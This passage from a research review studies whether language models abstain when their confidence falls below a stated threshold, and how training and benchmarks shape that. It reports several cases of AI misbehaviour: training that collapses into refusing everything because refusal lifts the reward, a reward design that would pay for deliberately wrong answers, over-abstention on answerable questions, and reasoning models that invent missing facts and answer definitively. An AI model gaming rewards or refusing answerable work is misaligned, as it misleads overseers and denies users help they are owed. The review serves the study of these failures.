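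Plaut and colleagues then used 20 questions with known answers to choose a confidence cutoff for each model, and withheld answers whose confidence fell below it. With a 2-point penalty for each error, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and Llama 3 8B's from −24.3 to 10.3. But five of the 14 models scored slightly below zero, which is worse than always abstaining. The researchers applied the cutoff themselves, so the experiment measured the information in the models' probabilities, not the models' own decisions to abstain.

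They conclude that tuning distorts information about uncertainty without erasing it. However, they tested no pretrained models, so they could have missed some loss of information. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate (67%), but their AUROCs were 0.60 and 0.76. Differences in either tuning or pretraining could explain this gap.

Moon compared the ranking after supervised fine-tuning with the ranking after preference optimization in the same model families. After temperature scaling, preference optimization changed the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by between −0.016 and +0.007, so it barely affected the ranking. The comparison did not include the pretrained models, so it does not show whether supervised fine-tuning changed the ranking.

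#### Calibration can worsen while the response to thresholds grows

Moon's results by stage also show that calibration and responsiveness can move in opposite directions. The table lists overconfidence on multiple-choice questions alongside the score from the test that supplied a probability of being correct. A score of 0 means the model ignored the threshold, and 1 means it applied the threshold exactly.

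| Family | Overconfidence, after supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Threshold score, after supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 18 points | 26 points | 0.037 | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 19 | 25 | 0.030 | 0.048 | 0.053 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10 | 24 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 16 | 25 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.035 |

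In every family, preference optimization made the model more overconfident and slightly more responsive to the stated threshold. SmolLM3's checkpoint from before instruction tuning scored −0.001 for responsiveness. All these scores are very low, and the gains did not make abstention more consistent. With the plain prompt, the share of questions on which OLMo 3's decisions reversed rose from 30% after supervised fine-tuning to 40% in the released model. In the other families, this share changed by about one percentage point or less.

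### Why pretrained models are hard to test

SmolLM3's results suggest that a pretrained model may continue an instruction as text instead of following it. Researchers can avoid this problem in two main ways, but neither tests quite the same thing as a plain instruction.

One way to test a pretrained model is to put worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, a threshold and either an answer or "I don't know". The model can continue that pattern. But if the examples contain more abstentions at higher thresholds, it may copy the link between a high number and "I don't know" without using its confidence. The examples also teach the task, so the result measures how well the model learns the rule from them.

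The other way to compare the models is to read their probabilities and apply the threshold in ordinary code. This works even if a model never writes a usable reply. But the code makes abstention rise with the threshold for pretrained and tuned models alike, so this method can only compare how accurate their confidence is, not how well they follow a threshold.

Even that comparison depends on which probabilities the researcher uses. Moon measured the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer. For the pretrained OLMo 3, which answered after worked examples, this average ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.89. For two tuned reasoning models from the same family, the AUROCs were 0.45 and 0.55. Their lower scores may reflect longer replies, in which many tokens have little to do with whether the answer is right, rather than damage from tuning. When Moon asked the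 released OLMo 3 7B, another tuned model, whether its answer was true, the probability of "true" had an AUROC of 0.81 on a larger set of questions.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes evidence that tuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when a user supplies it. Pretrained models have no chat format to mark that difference. A researcher who asked the true-or-false question in each model's natural format would therefore be comparing the formats as well as the models.

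### A matched comparison

Gemma 3 27B would be a good model for a matched comparison of pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Both are available, and the tuned version abstained more as the threshold rose under at least one prompt. Moon's smaller families have more public checkpoints, but their tuned versions responded so weakly to the threshold that finding no difference from the pretrained versions would not be very informative.

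The test could use the 1,000 four-option questions from Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, with 11 thresholds and a fifth option for abstaining. It would have three conditions:

- the pretrained model with worked examples in plain text
- the tuned model with exactly the same text
- the tuned model with the same text inside its chat template

Comparing the first two would show the effect of tuning, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the template. Running the tuned model again without examples would show how much it relies on them.

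The two models may differ in their chances of answering a factual question correctly, so the worked examples should use games of chance instead. If a bag holds seven red balls and three blue ones, "red" has a 70% chance of being the correct guess for a randomly drawn ball, whichever model is tested. The example should show the answer "red" at a threshold of 50% and an abstention at 90%. Every prompt would include the same examples, and only the threshold for the final question would change.

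A model could still learn from such examples that a bigger number means "abstain". To check for this, the researchers would also run the reversed instruction, which sets a limit on the chance of being *wrong*, with the examples changed to match.

Before the sweep, each model would answer the questions in the same plain-text format, without an option to abstain, to measure its confidence. Half the questions would be used to recalibrate each model separately. If the two models then switched to abstaining at the same recalibrated confidence, the experiment would show no sign that tuning had changed the decision rule. A difference would mean either that tuning had changed how the model uses its confidence or that the measure had missed part of the confidence it uses.

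The researchers would record the probability of each option instead of having the model write a reply. They would also check that the five options together receive most of the probability, because SmolLM3's checkpoint from before instruction tuning gave the offered letters less than half of the probability on every true-or-false question. With five wordings fixed in advance, the three main conditions would need 165,000 short prompts.

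If abstention rose with the threshold only in the tuned model, tuning probably taught it to use the instruction. If abstention rose about equally in both models, the worked examples would be enough to produce the rise, and tuning would add little. If it rose only in the pretrained model, tuning would have damaged an existing ability. Repeating the test on the intermediate checkpoints of a family such as OLMo 3, preferably at its largest size, could then show which stage of tuning caused the difference.

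## Models trained to follow a threshold

Researchers can also reward a model directly for following a threshold. Success would show that a model can learn this behavior, but not that ordinary instruction-tuned models already have it. The first reported attempt to train a single model to follow all thresholds failed, but a later attempt with nearly the same reward largely worked.

Earlier methods taught models to refuse at one fixed level. *R-Tuning* (2023) introduced a method that finds the questions a model gets wrong, then fine-tunes it to write "I don't know" on them. The tuned LLaMA models were more accurate on the questions they answered than models that answered everything. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applied the method to models that look up documents. The training data fix the boundary between answering and refusing, so a user can't adjust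 how cautious the model is.

Mohamadi and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers, and trained a separate model for each size of penalty. These models did better than a single model trained on all the penalties, with the current penalty stated in its prompt. According to Moon, the single model responded only weakly to the penalty.

### A random threshold in every prompt

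Wu and colleagues at ByteDance Seed, Carnegie Mellon and Fudan wanted one model whose confidence threshold a user could adjust. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with four billion parameters, on the mathematics problems in DAPO-Math-17k. For each problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and added Kalai and colleagues' proposed instruction, which includes the threshold and the scores. The model received rewards that matched those scores, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

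A model with a 70% chance of solving a problem scores an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4 by answering at t = 0.5, but 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 by answering at t = 0.9. To maximize its expected score, it should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9.

Training didn't teach the model to refuse more often as the threshold t rose. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, its refusal and error rates hardly changed with t at any stage of training. It refused too often even at t = 0, where it should always answer, and still gave wrong answers at t = 1. Errors became rarer during training, but by about the same amount at every threshold. Wu and colleagues thought the model failed to learn because the random thresholds made the training signal too noisy.

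### How the threshold drops out of the training signal

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation. Wu and colleagues had used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of replies to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that reply.

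Dividing by the standard deviation can remove the threshold's effect. Suppose a group of eight replies contains seven abstentions and one answer. The table shows what happens to the answer.

| Threshold | Answer | Reward | Minus the group average | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Right | 1 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| 0.5 | Wrong | −1 | −0.875 | −2.65 |
| 0.9 | Right | 1 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
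| 0.9 | Wrong | −9 | −7.875 | −2.65 |

In the last column, a wrong answer counts exactly as much as a right one at both thresholds, so the model learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, whatever threshold the prompt states. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, also conclude that when answers are rare, this step turns every penalty into a penalty of 1 and moves the learned threshold to 50%.

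A group of replies to the same prompt keeps some information about t only if it contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He et al. found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Sampling 16 replies per prompt instead of eight didn't solve the problem.

He and colleagues first remove the division. Without it, a few prompts with high thresholds can dominate training, because a wrong answer at t = 0.99 loses 99 points. They therefore multiply all the rewards for a prompt by (1 − t)^b. When b = 0 the rewards stay the same, and when b = 1 a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. The multiplier changes how much each prompt influences training without changing the best decision. They raise b gradually from 0 to 1, so that the model gets a strong signal about thresholds early on and more stable training later.

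### One model across many thresholds

He and colleagues trained two pretrained models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, on 30,000 examples. Half were mathematics problems, and the rest were questions about supplied paragraphs, taken from a version of HotpotQA that sometimes leaves out the paragraphs needed for the answer. The training thresholds ranged from 0 to 0.9. They prompted the model to work through the problem, assess its confidence and answer only if its confidence was at least the threshold.

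Averaged over eight test sets, the 4B model's abstention rate rose from about 19% at a threshold of 0.1 to 49% at 0.9. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, nine points short of the highest threshold. When the researchers repeated Wu and colleagues' original method, the curves for different thresholds again overlapped almost completely. Putting the division back into the new method made its curves overlap too, which is good evidence that the division was a main cause of the original failure.

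A model trained only to give correct answers also hardly changed its behavior as the threshold changed when given the same prompt. The ability to follow the threshold therefore came from rewards that depended on it, since reinforcement learning on the same kind of questions was not enough.

#### Reversals in a fine sweep

He and colleagues also tested thresholds from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, with 1,024 replies per problem at each threshold. Abstention rose steadily overall, and the trend continued above 0.9, a range the model wasn't trained on. As the threshold rose, wrong answers disappeared much faster than right ones, so the model wasn't just abstaining at random more often.

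The curve dipped between some neighboring thresholds, which He and colleagues attribute to sampling noise. With 60 problems, each point is based on about 61,000 replies, so the standard error from sampling is at most 0.2 percentage points. Noise could explain dips of up to about half a percentage point, but not much larger ones. He and colleagues don't report how often abstention on a single problem became less likely as the threshold rose, and they explicitly don't assume that the model uses one fixed confidence to make its decisions at different thresholds.

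#### Questions unlike the training data

The same training transferred unevenly. He et al. measure a model's shortfall, which is how far the accuracy of its answers falls below the threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. A model whose answers were always wrong would have a shortfall of 0.45.

| Test set | Shortfall, 4B | Shortfall, 30B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
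| HotpotQA | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| MMLU-Pro (science questions) | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.157 | 0.072 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 0.259 | 0.209 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.381 | 0.368 |

SimpleQA Verified contains the same kind of short factual questions as the main experiments on untrained models. The 4B model's shortfall of 0.381 on this dataset means that only about 8% of its answers were right. The model trained only for correctness had almost the same shortfall but lost twice as many points, so the new training made the model answer fewer of these questions without making it much better at choosing which ones to answer. Both models would have scored higher by always abstaining.

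Average shortfall is also a poor test of whether a model follows the threshold, because a model can achieve a small shortfall by being cautious at every threshold. With b fixed at 1, the abstention curves for different thresholds nearly overlapped, yet the average shortfall over the eight sets was 0.109, slightly better than the 0.114 of the model that did respond to the threshold.

### A weak response in a larger model

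Terven and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and tested it at three more that weren't used in training. The table gives the percentage of 200 TriviaQA questions on which each version abstained. The figures for the trained versions are averages over three training runs.

| Version | 60% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
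| Before training | 22.0 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Trained, penalty follows the threshold | 70.2 | 69.2 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| Trained, penalty fixed | 53.7 | 52.7 | 52.5 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| Separate answer checker | 54.3 | 57.7 | 66.5 | 81.2 | 89.7 | 98.7 |

Training more than tripled abstention, but raising the threshold from 60% to 95% still increased it by only about 5 points, compared with 3 before training. In the version whose reward ignored the stated threshold, abstention rose by about 3 points. On the full test of 2,000 questions, making the penalty follow the threshold during training gave no visible extra control. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% increased abstention by 2.0 points with that penalty and by 2.2 points with a fixed one.

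Abstention also fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point when the threshold rose from 60% to 65%, both before and after training. That is one or two of 200 questions, so it could easily be noise.

The reward may explain the weak response. Terven and colleagues didn't divide by the standard deviation, but they used the same scoring rule as He and colleagues' b = 1 setting, which also failed to separate the thresholds. Under this rule, a right answer always earns one point more than a wrong one, so a group of replies that all give answers carries no information about the threshold. But Terven and colleagues also used only 504 training questions and didn't let the model reason before answering, which could also have weakened the response.

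### Training confidence and leaving the decision to code

The last row of the table comes from a different approach. A separately trained copy of the model estimates the chance that an answer is right, and ordinary code applies the threshold.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its own confidence accurately, without deciding whether to answer. Their method, RLCR, has the model reason, give an answer, analyze its uncertainty and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

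y − (q − y)².

The first term rewards correctness and the second penalizes inaccurate confidence. If the model has an 80% chance of being right, stating 0.8 gives an average reward of 0.64, while stating 1 gives 0.60. In general, a model with chance c of being right maximizes its average reward by stating q = c, which gives c². Because c² rises with c, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

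Some rewards for accurate confidence lack this second property. If the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, a model that gave an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, and honestly reported 50% confidence, would earn an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained the base Qwen2.5-7B model on 20,000 HotpotQA examples. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including ones on trivia, mathematics and science.

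| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. But the RLCR model's AUROC was 0.69, so it still often gave a wrong answer higher confidence than a right one. On the other datasets, its confidence and accuracy remained 21 points apart on average.

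Using this confidence to decide when to abstain requires an added rule, such as withholding the answer if the confidence q is below the threshold t. He et al. applied such a rule to their own RLCR models. The models' confidences were all round numbers such as 0.7 or 0.8, so thresholds of 0.71 and 0.79 led to the same decisions. With the 30B model, training for stated thresholds gave a higher average score than RLCR (0.188 against 0.146), but with the 4B model RLCR scored higher (0.173 against 0.153).

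#### The link between the two rewards

Wu and colleagues turned to stated confidence after their random thresholds failed, and arrived at the same reward as RLCR by another route. Suppose a model states a confidence q, and code answers at every threshold up to q and abstains above it. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is

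2qy − q², which equals y − (q − y)².

Each reply trains the model for every threshold at once, rather than for one randomly chosen threshold. A variant that gives more weight to very low and very high thresholds produces a logarithmic reward instead.

The remaining strategy does not require the model to state its confidence. PPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward a reply will receive. If replies are rewarded for correctness, the critic's prediction at the end of a reply can serve as the probability that the reply is right.

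Wu and colleagues trained these versions on mathematics alone and tested them on BeyondAIME (100 very hard mathematics problems) and SimpleQA. They compared the results with those of the original model, a model trained with PPO only for correctness, and frontier models that stated a confidence when asked. In the table, a good decision at a 50% threshold means giving a right answer or withholding a wrong one. Calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE.

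| Test | Model | Accuracy if it answers everything | AUROC | Calibration error | Good decisions at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | Before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 33.8% |
| BeyondAIME | Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 38.8% |
| BeyondAIME | Confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 78.2% |
| BeyondAIME | Critic | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 79.7% |
| BeyondAIME | GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 71.8% |
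| SimpleQA | Before training | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 | 14.2% |
| SimpleQA | Confidence reward | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 | 54.0% |
| SimpleQA | Critic | 3.1% | 0.73 | 0.67 | 23.6% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 | 72.9% |

These figures imply that at a 50% threshold, at most 31% of the model's answers to the mathematics problems were right before training, and at least 64% were right after training with the confidence reward. Wu and colleagues plot the rates at the other thresholds and report that errors fell quickly as the threshold rose, reaching zero at 100%. Over all thresholds combined, the trained model's ratio of right to wrong answers was about 2.2 times its ratio when it answered everything, compared with 1.1 times before training. Both multiples assume that the paper's logarithms are natural.

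Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects. Training made their model better at ranking its SimpleQA answers, raising the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70, but its confidence remained far too high to use with a stated threshold. By the same calculation, at most 11% of its answers were right at a threshold of 50%. Always abstaining would have been a good decision on 94% of SimpleQA questions.

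In these results, code decided each time whether to answer or abstain, so the steady rise in abstention is not evidence that the model could follow a threshold in its instructions.

### Abstaining too much

Training with penalties can teach a model to avoid errors by answering less often, even when it could have answered correctly. At the 60% threshold, Qwen3-14B correctly answered about 44% of the TriviaQA panel before Terven and colleagues trained it, and about 22% afterwards. At the same threshold, the separate checker kept correct answers to 38% of the questions, with fewer errors than the trained model. So the trained model withheld many answers that a better judge of Qwen3-14B's answers would have accepted.

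A fixed penalty can lead to all-or-nothing behavior. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which initially got 70% of its answers right on GSM8K training problems. With a penalty of about 2.9, answering scores better than abstaining only if accuracy is above 75%. The model's accuracy passed that level within 40 steps, so it still answered 94% of problems after training. With a penalty of about 9.4, the required accuracy is 90%. The model reached only 77% to 80%, and by step 80 it had stopped answering altogether instead of continuing to answer the easiest problems.

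Che and colleagues explain how such a collapse can escape notice. A model that loses points by answering everything can raise its average reward to zero by refusing everything, so the training curve looks like progress. As the model abstains more, it also produces fewer answers, leaving fewer examples that could teach it to answer again. Che and colleagues recommend training the model to state its confidence and applying the threshold afterwards, as in RLCR. Results from He and colleagues show that a model can learn to choose for itself when to abstain without collapsing. At a threshold of 0, where a model should always answer, their 4B model's accuracy was 57.4%, close to the 58.2% of the model trained only for correctness.

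*TIAR* (2026) proposes another way to discourage needless abstention. It adjusts the training signal for abstaining by 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the model's attempts at the question that were right. If three out of four attempts are right, the signal falls by 0.5, and if one out of four is right, it rises by 0.5. The adjustment always changes sign at 50%, so a user can't choose the threshold.

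### Has the model learned the rule or the prompt?

In both training and testing, He and colleagues used the same prompt, always with a decimal threshold and "I am not sure" as the reply for abstaining. The model handled new numbers and new subjects, but it wasn't tested on new instructions. It may have learned only how to respond to a number at one place in a familiar sentence. This is a serious possibility, because Kumaran and colleagues could make Gemma follow or ignore a threshold by paraphrasing the prompt.

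Researchers could test the trained model with "75%" instead of 0.75, a different phrase for abstaining, a prompt that gives only a penalty, or the reversed instruction, which limits the chance of being wrong.

Mohamadi and colleagues had argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every penalty, but a model with four billion parameters learned to respond to a wide range of thresholds. Model size alone therefore can't explain why the much larger models that Wang and colleagues tested hardly responded to penalties. Those larger models may have the ability and need a different prompt to show it, but the training results can't establish that, because the 4B model acquired its response from 30,000 examples with rewards that depended on the threshold. Each version was trained only once, so it is also unclear how reliably the method would work again.

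## Evidence from tasks beyond short factual questions

Nearly all the threshold and penalty sweeps so far used questions with one checkable answer, such as a name, a number or a lettered option. Some of these questions came from professional exams, such as the medical questions that Mohamadi and colleagues used. No comparable sweep appears to exist for long-form writing, or for medical work beyond exam questions. Most studies of other tasks measure how often models abstain under one fixed instruction, so they don't show whether the models would abstain more at a higher threshold.

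### Medical and professional questions

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested models on medical multiple-choice questions, with and without an option to abstain. Qwen3-14B abstained on 22.2% of the questions when the prompt had no worked examples, but on only 1.3% when it did. The examples also made its answers more accurate, so some of the drop may have been justified. On altered questions, which the models got right less often, abstention rose in five of six comparisons across three Qwen3 models.

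Qwen3-14B doesn't seem to have abstained on the questions it was more likely to get wrong, though. When it had to answer and saw no examples, it got 47.8% right. When it could abstain, it answered 77.8% of the questions and got 37.2% of all the questions right. If the paper counts abstentions as not right, 48% of its answers were right, which is about what abstaining at random would have produced.

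Researchers can also raise the stakes by describing them in the prompt. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests models on questions about images, includes a prompt in which the user will be fined and imprisoned for any mistakes, and the model should answer only if it is "super confident". Researchers can use such a prompt to test whether a model becomes more cautious, but not whether it is cautious enough, because "super confident" doesn't specify a numerical threshold.

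#### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience*, from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, tested knowledge in six professional domains, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its 6,000 English-language questions have short answers but cover less familiar facts than most trivia. One question is which JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop.

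The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. It states neither a threshold nor a score. The Omniscience Index then scores the replies as

100 × (right answers − wrong answers)/(all questions).

A wrong answer therefore has a penalty of 1, which implies a threshold of 50%, but the models aren't told this. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right.

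At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained, which scores zero, would have come fourth. Scores have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis's newer *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaves out questions that had become too easy, and its best score in early November 2026 was 54. The table shows some of the leading models, with approximate shares of wrong and withheld answers calculated from the published figures.

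| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original, 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | Original, 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Original, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
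| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

The ranking depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 would lead Gemini 4 Carbon by 68 to 59. With a penalty of 9, the same replies would score −130 for Claude and about +18 for Gemini. Gemini's behavior is much better for a user who wants a 90% threshold. But this comparison assumes that Claude would give the same replies if the prompt stated that threshold, which can't be tested with one prompt and one scoring rule.

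Like the scores in the *Nature* experiment, the index can't show whether Claude's errors come from overconfidence or from guessing when its confidence is low.

The hallucination rate has a different weakness in that it doesn't account for withheld answers that would have been right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, at one point had the lowest rate on the original version, at 1%. A program that always abstained would have a rate of 0%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate parts of the company's overall index, with accuracy counting twice as much. The always-abstaining program would still get a third of the available marks for this test.

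### Questions that have no answer

A model can have a good reason to abstain that has nothing to do with gaps in its knowledge. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets that contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with questions that models should answer. They distinguish six overlapping kinds of unanswerable question:

- **Answer unknown:** nobody has established the answer.
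- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue, such as "In what year did Switzerland join the EU?"
- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- **Subjective:** the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- **Underspecified context:** the problem lacks necessary details.
- **Underspecified intent:** it is unclear what the user is asking for.

For three of the datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. That might leave only "How many apples does she have left?"

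Their definition of abstention is broader than SimpleQA's. It can include replies that express uncertainty, add caveats or answer only part of the question. Llama 3.1 8B judged the replies and was correct on 88% of a human-labelled sample. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

Across 20 models, recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

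#### The effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training is meant to help with.

Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell. When Kirichenko and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, the results were mixed. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training with rewards for correct answers teaches models to sound definite. *Answering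 the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain accordingly.

They also compared a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the Tulu 3 models trained from it. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization raised recall on most kinds of question, but supervised fine-tuning sharply lowered it on problems with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then reduced abstention. Tuning can therefore change which questions a model declines as well as how many.

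A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention recall in ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant increase in needless abstention. But none of these tests gave models a confidence threshold. They measure whether models abstain when they should, not whether abstention rises with the threshold or starts with the least certain answers.

#### When abstention comes with high confidence

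In one of the paper's examples, a dog's owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. A model can rightly assign 99% probability to the question having no answer as it stands. The right response is to request the weight, which counts as abstaining, whether the threshold is 50%, 75% or 90%, so a flat abstention rate is correct here.

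Let a be the probability that the question has an answer, and let c be the probability that the model's answer is right if an answer exists. The overall chance of being right is a × c, and the model should answer when this is at least the threshold t. For the dog question, a is 0.01, so no dose can have more than a 1% chance of being right. For the Frank Rosenblatt Award question, a might be 0.99 and c might be 0.4, giving about 0.40. At a 50% threshold the model should abstain on both, but it can say exactly what information is missing from the dog question, whereas it should answer the award question with "I don't know".

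If researchers ask the model how sure it is of its *reply*, it may state 99% for the dog question, which it declined to answer. Suppose it also answers a factual question with 80% confidence at a threshold of 75%. Both decisions are right, but the withheld answer appears to have the higher confidence, which would lower the AUROC for abstention. Researchers can avoid this by asking for the probability that a specific answer is correct, or by keeping unanswerable questions separate.

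*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) shows that the ordinary confidence of small models mostly doesn't reflect both probabilities, so this problem is more than a minor one of measurement. Wagner tested five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions, and trained simple classifiers on the models' token probabilities and internal activity.

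| Source | Right or wrong answer (AUROC) | Answerable or unanswerable (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal activity | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The 0.97–0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that saw only the words of the questions reached 0.87. The two groups of questions differed in vocabulary and subject. Wagner therefore repeated the test on real questions from Reddit, some of which contained a false premise. Scores based on token probabilities were at or near chance (0.50–0.58), while those based on the models' internal activity reached 0.69–0.73. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.67 at best.

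Raising a threshold on this kind of confidence would remove many wrong answers but leave most answers to questions with false premises. With Llama 3.1 8B, Wagner used two thresholds, one for whether the question had an answer and one for whether the model's answer was right. This kept 75% of the correct answers while meeting fixed limits on both kinds of error, compared with 31% for a single threshold on answer confidence.

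#### Newer models with the right option removed

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. One condition included the right answer among the options, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. When the right answer was available, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. The Claude models abstained in 36% to 49% of replies and the Gemini models in about 6%.

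Removing the right answer raised abstention in every model, but by at most 11.1 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant in only two models. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra must therefore have picked a wrong option about nine times in ten when no right one was available. Abstention rates differed much more between models than between answerable and unanswerable questions for the same model. Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that a pretrained model chose "none of the above" too rarely, though some of the newer models have the opposite problem and often abstain when a right option exists.

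### Tasks where the model can look further

An agent, a model that can use tools such as a search engine or an image viewer, can answer, abstain or gather more evidence. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents on questions about satellite images. Abstaining was the right response to the 12 questions for which the available evidence was insufficient, and counted as wrong on all others. Each model tried each of the 12 questions three times.

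| Model | Abstained without sufficient evidence | Abstained on answerable recognition questions | Median tool calls before abstaining on the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 | 4.2% | 12 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 4.6% | 11.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 | 29.7% | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 38.8% | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 of 36 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% | – |

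The first five models all detected insufficient evidence almost perfectly, but GPT-6 Astra abstained about nine times as often as Claude Opus 5.5 on recognition questions that had an answer. In 95% of those abstentions, Astra hadn't viewed an image. Its confidence estimate may have been correct at that point, but viewing an image could have raised its confidence.

An agent's option to gather more information before answering complicates any threshold sweep. Suppose an agent is 60% sure of its answer and the threshold is 90%, with a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer. Abstaining now scores 0. Ten more tool calls would leave it either 95% or 25% sure, with equal probability. In the first case it would answer, with an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, and in the second it would abstain and score 0. Making the calls is therefore worth 0.25 points on average, before subtracting their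 cost.

At a threshold of 50%, the same agent could reasonably answer at once. A higher threshold might therefore make it search more rather than abstain more. It could decline a question at 75% after a short search, yet rightly answer it at 90% after a long one. Moon's tests for reversals assume that the stated threshold doesn't change the model's beliefs, but here it probably does. A sweep could fix the number of tool calls, or record the agent's confidence after its search.

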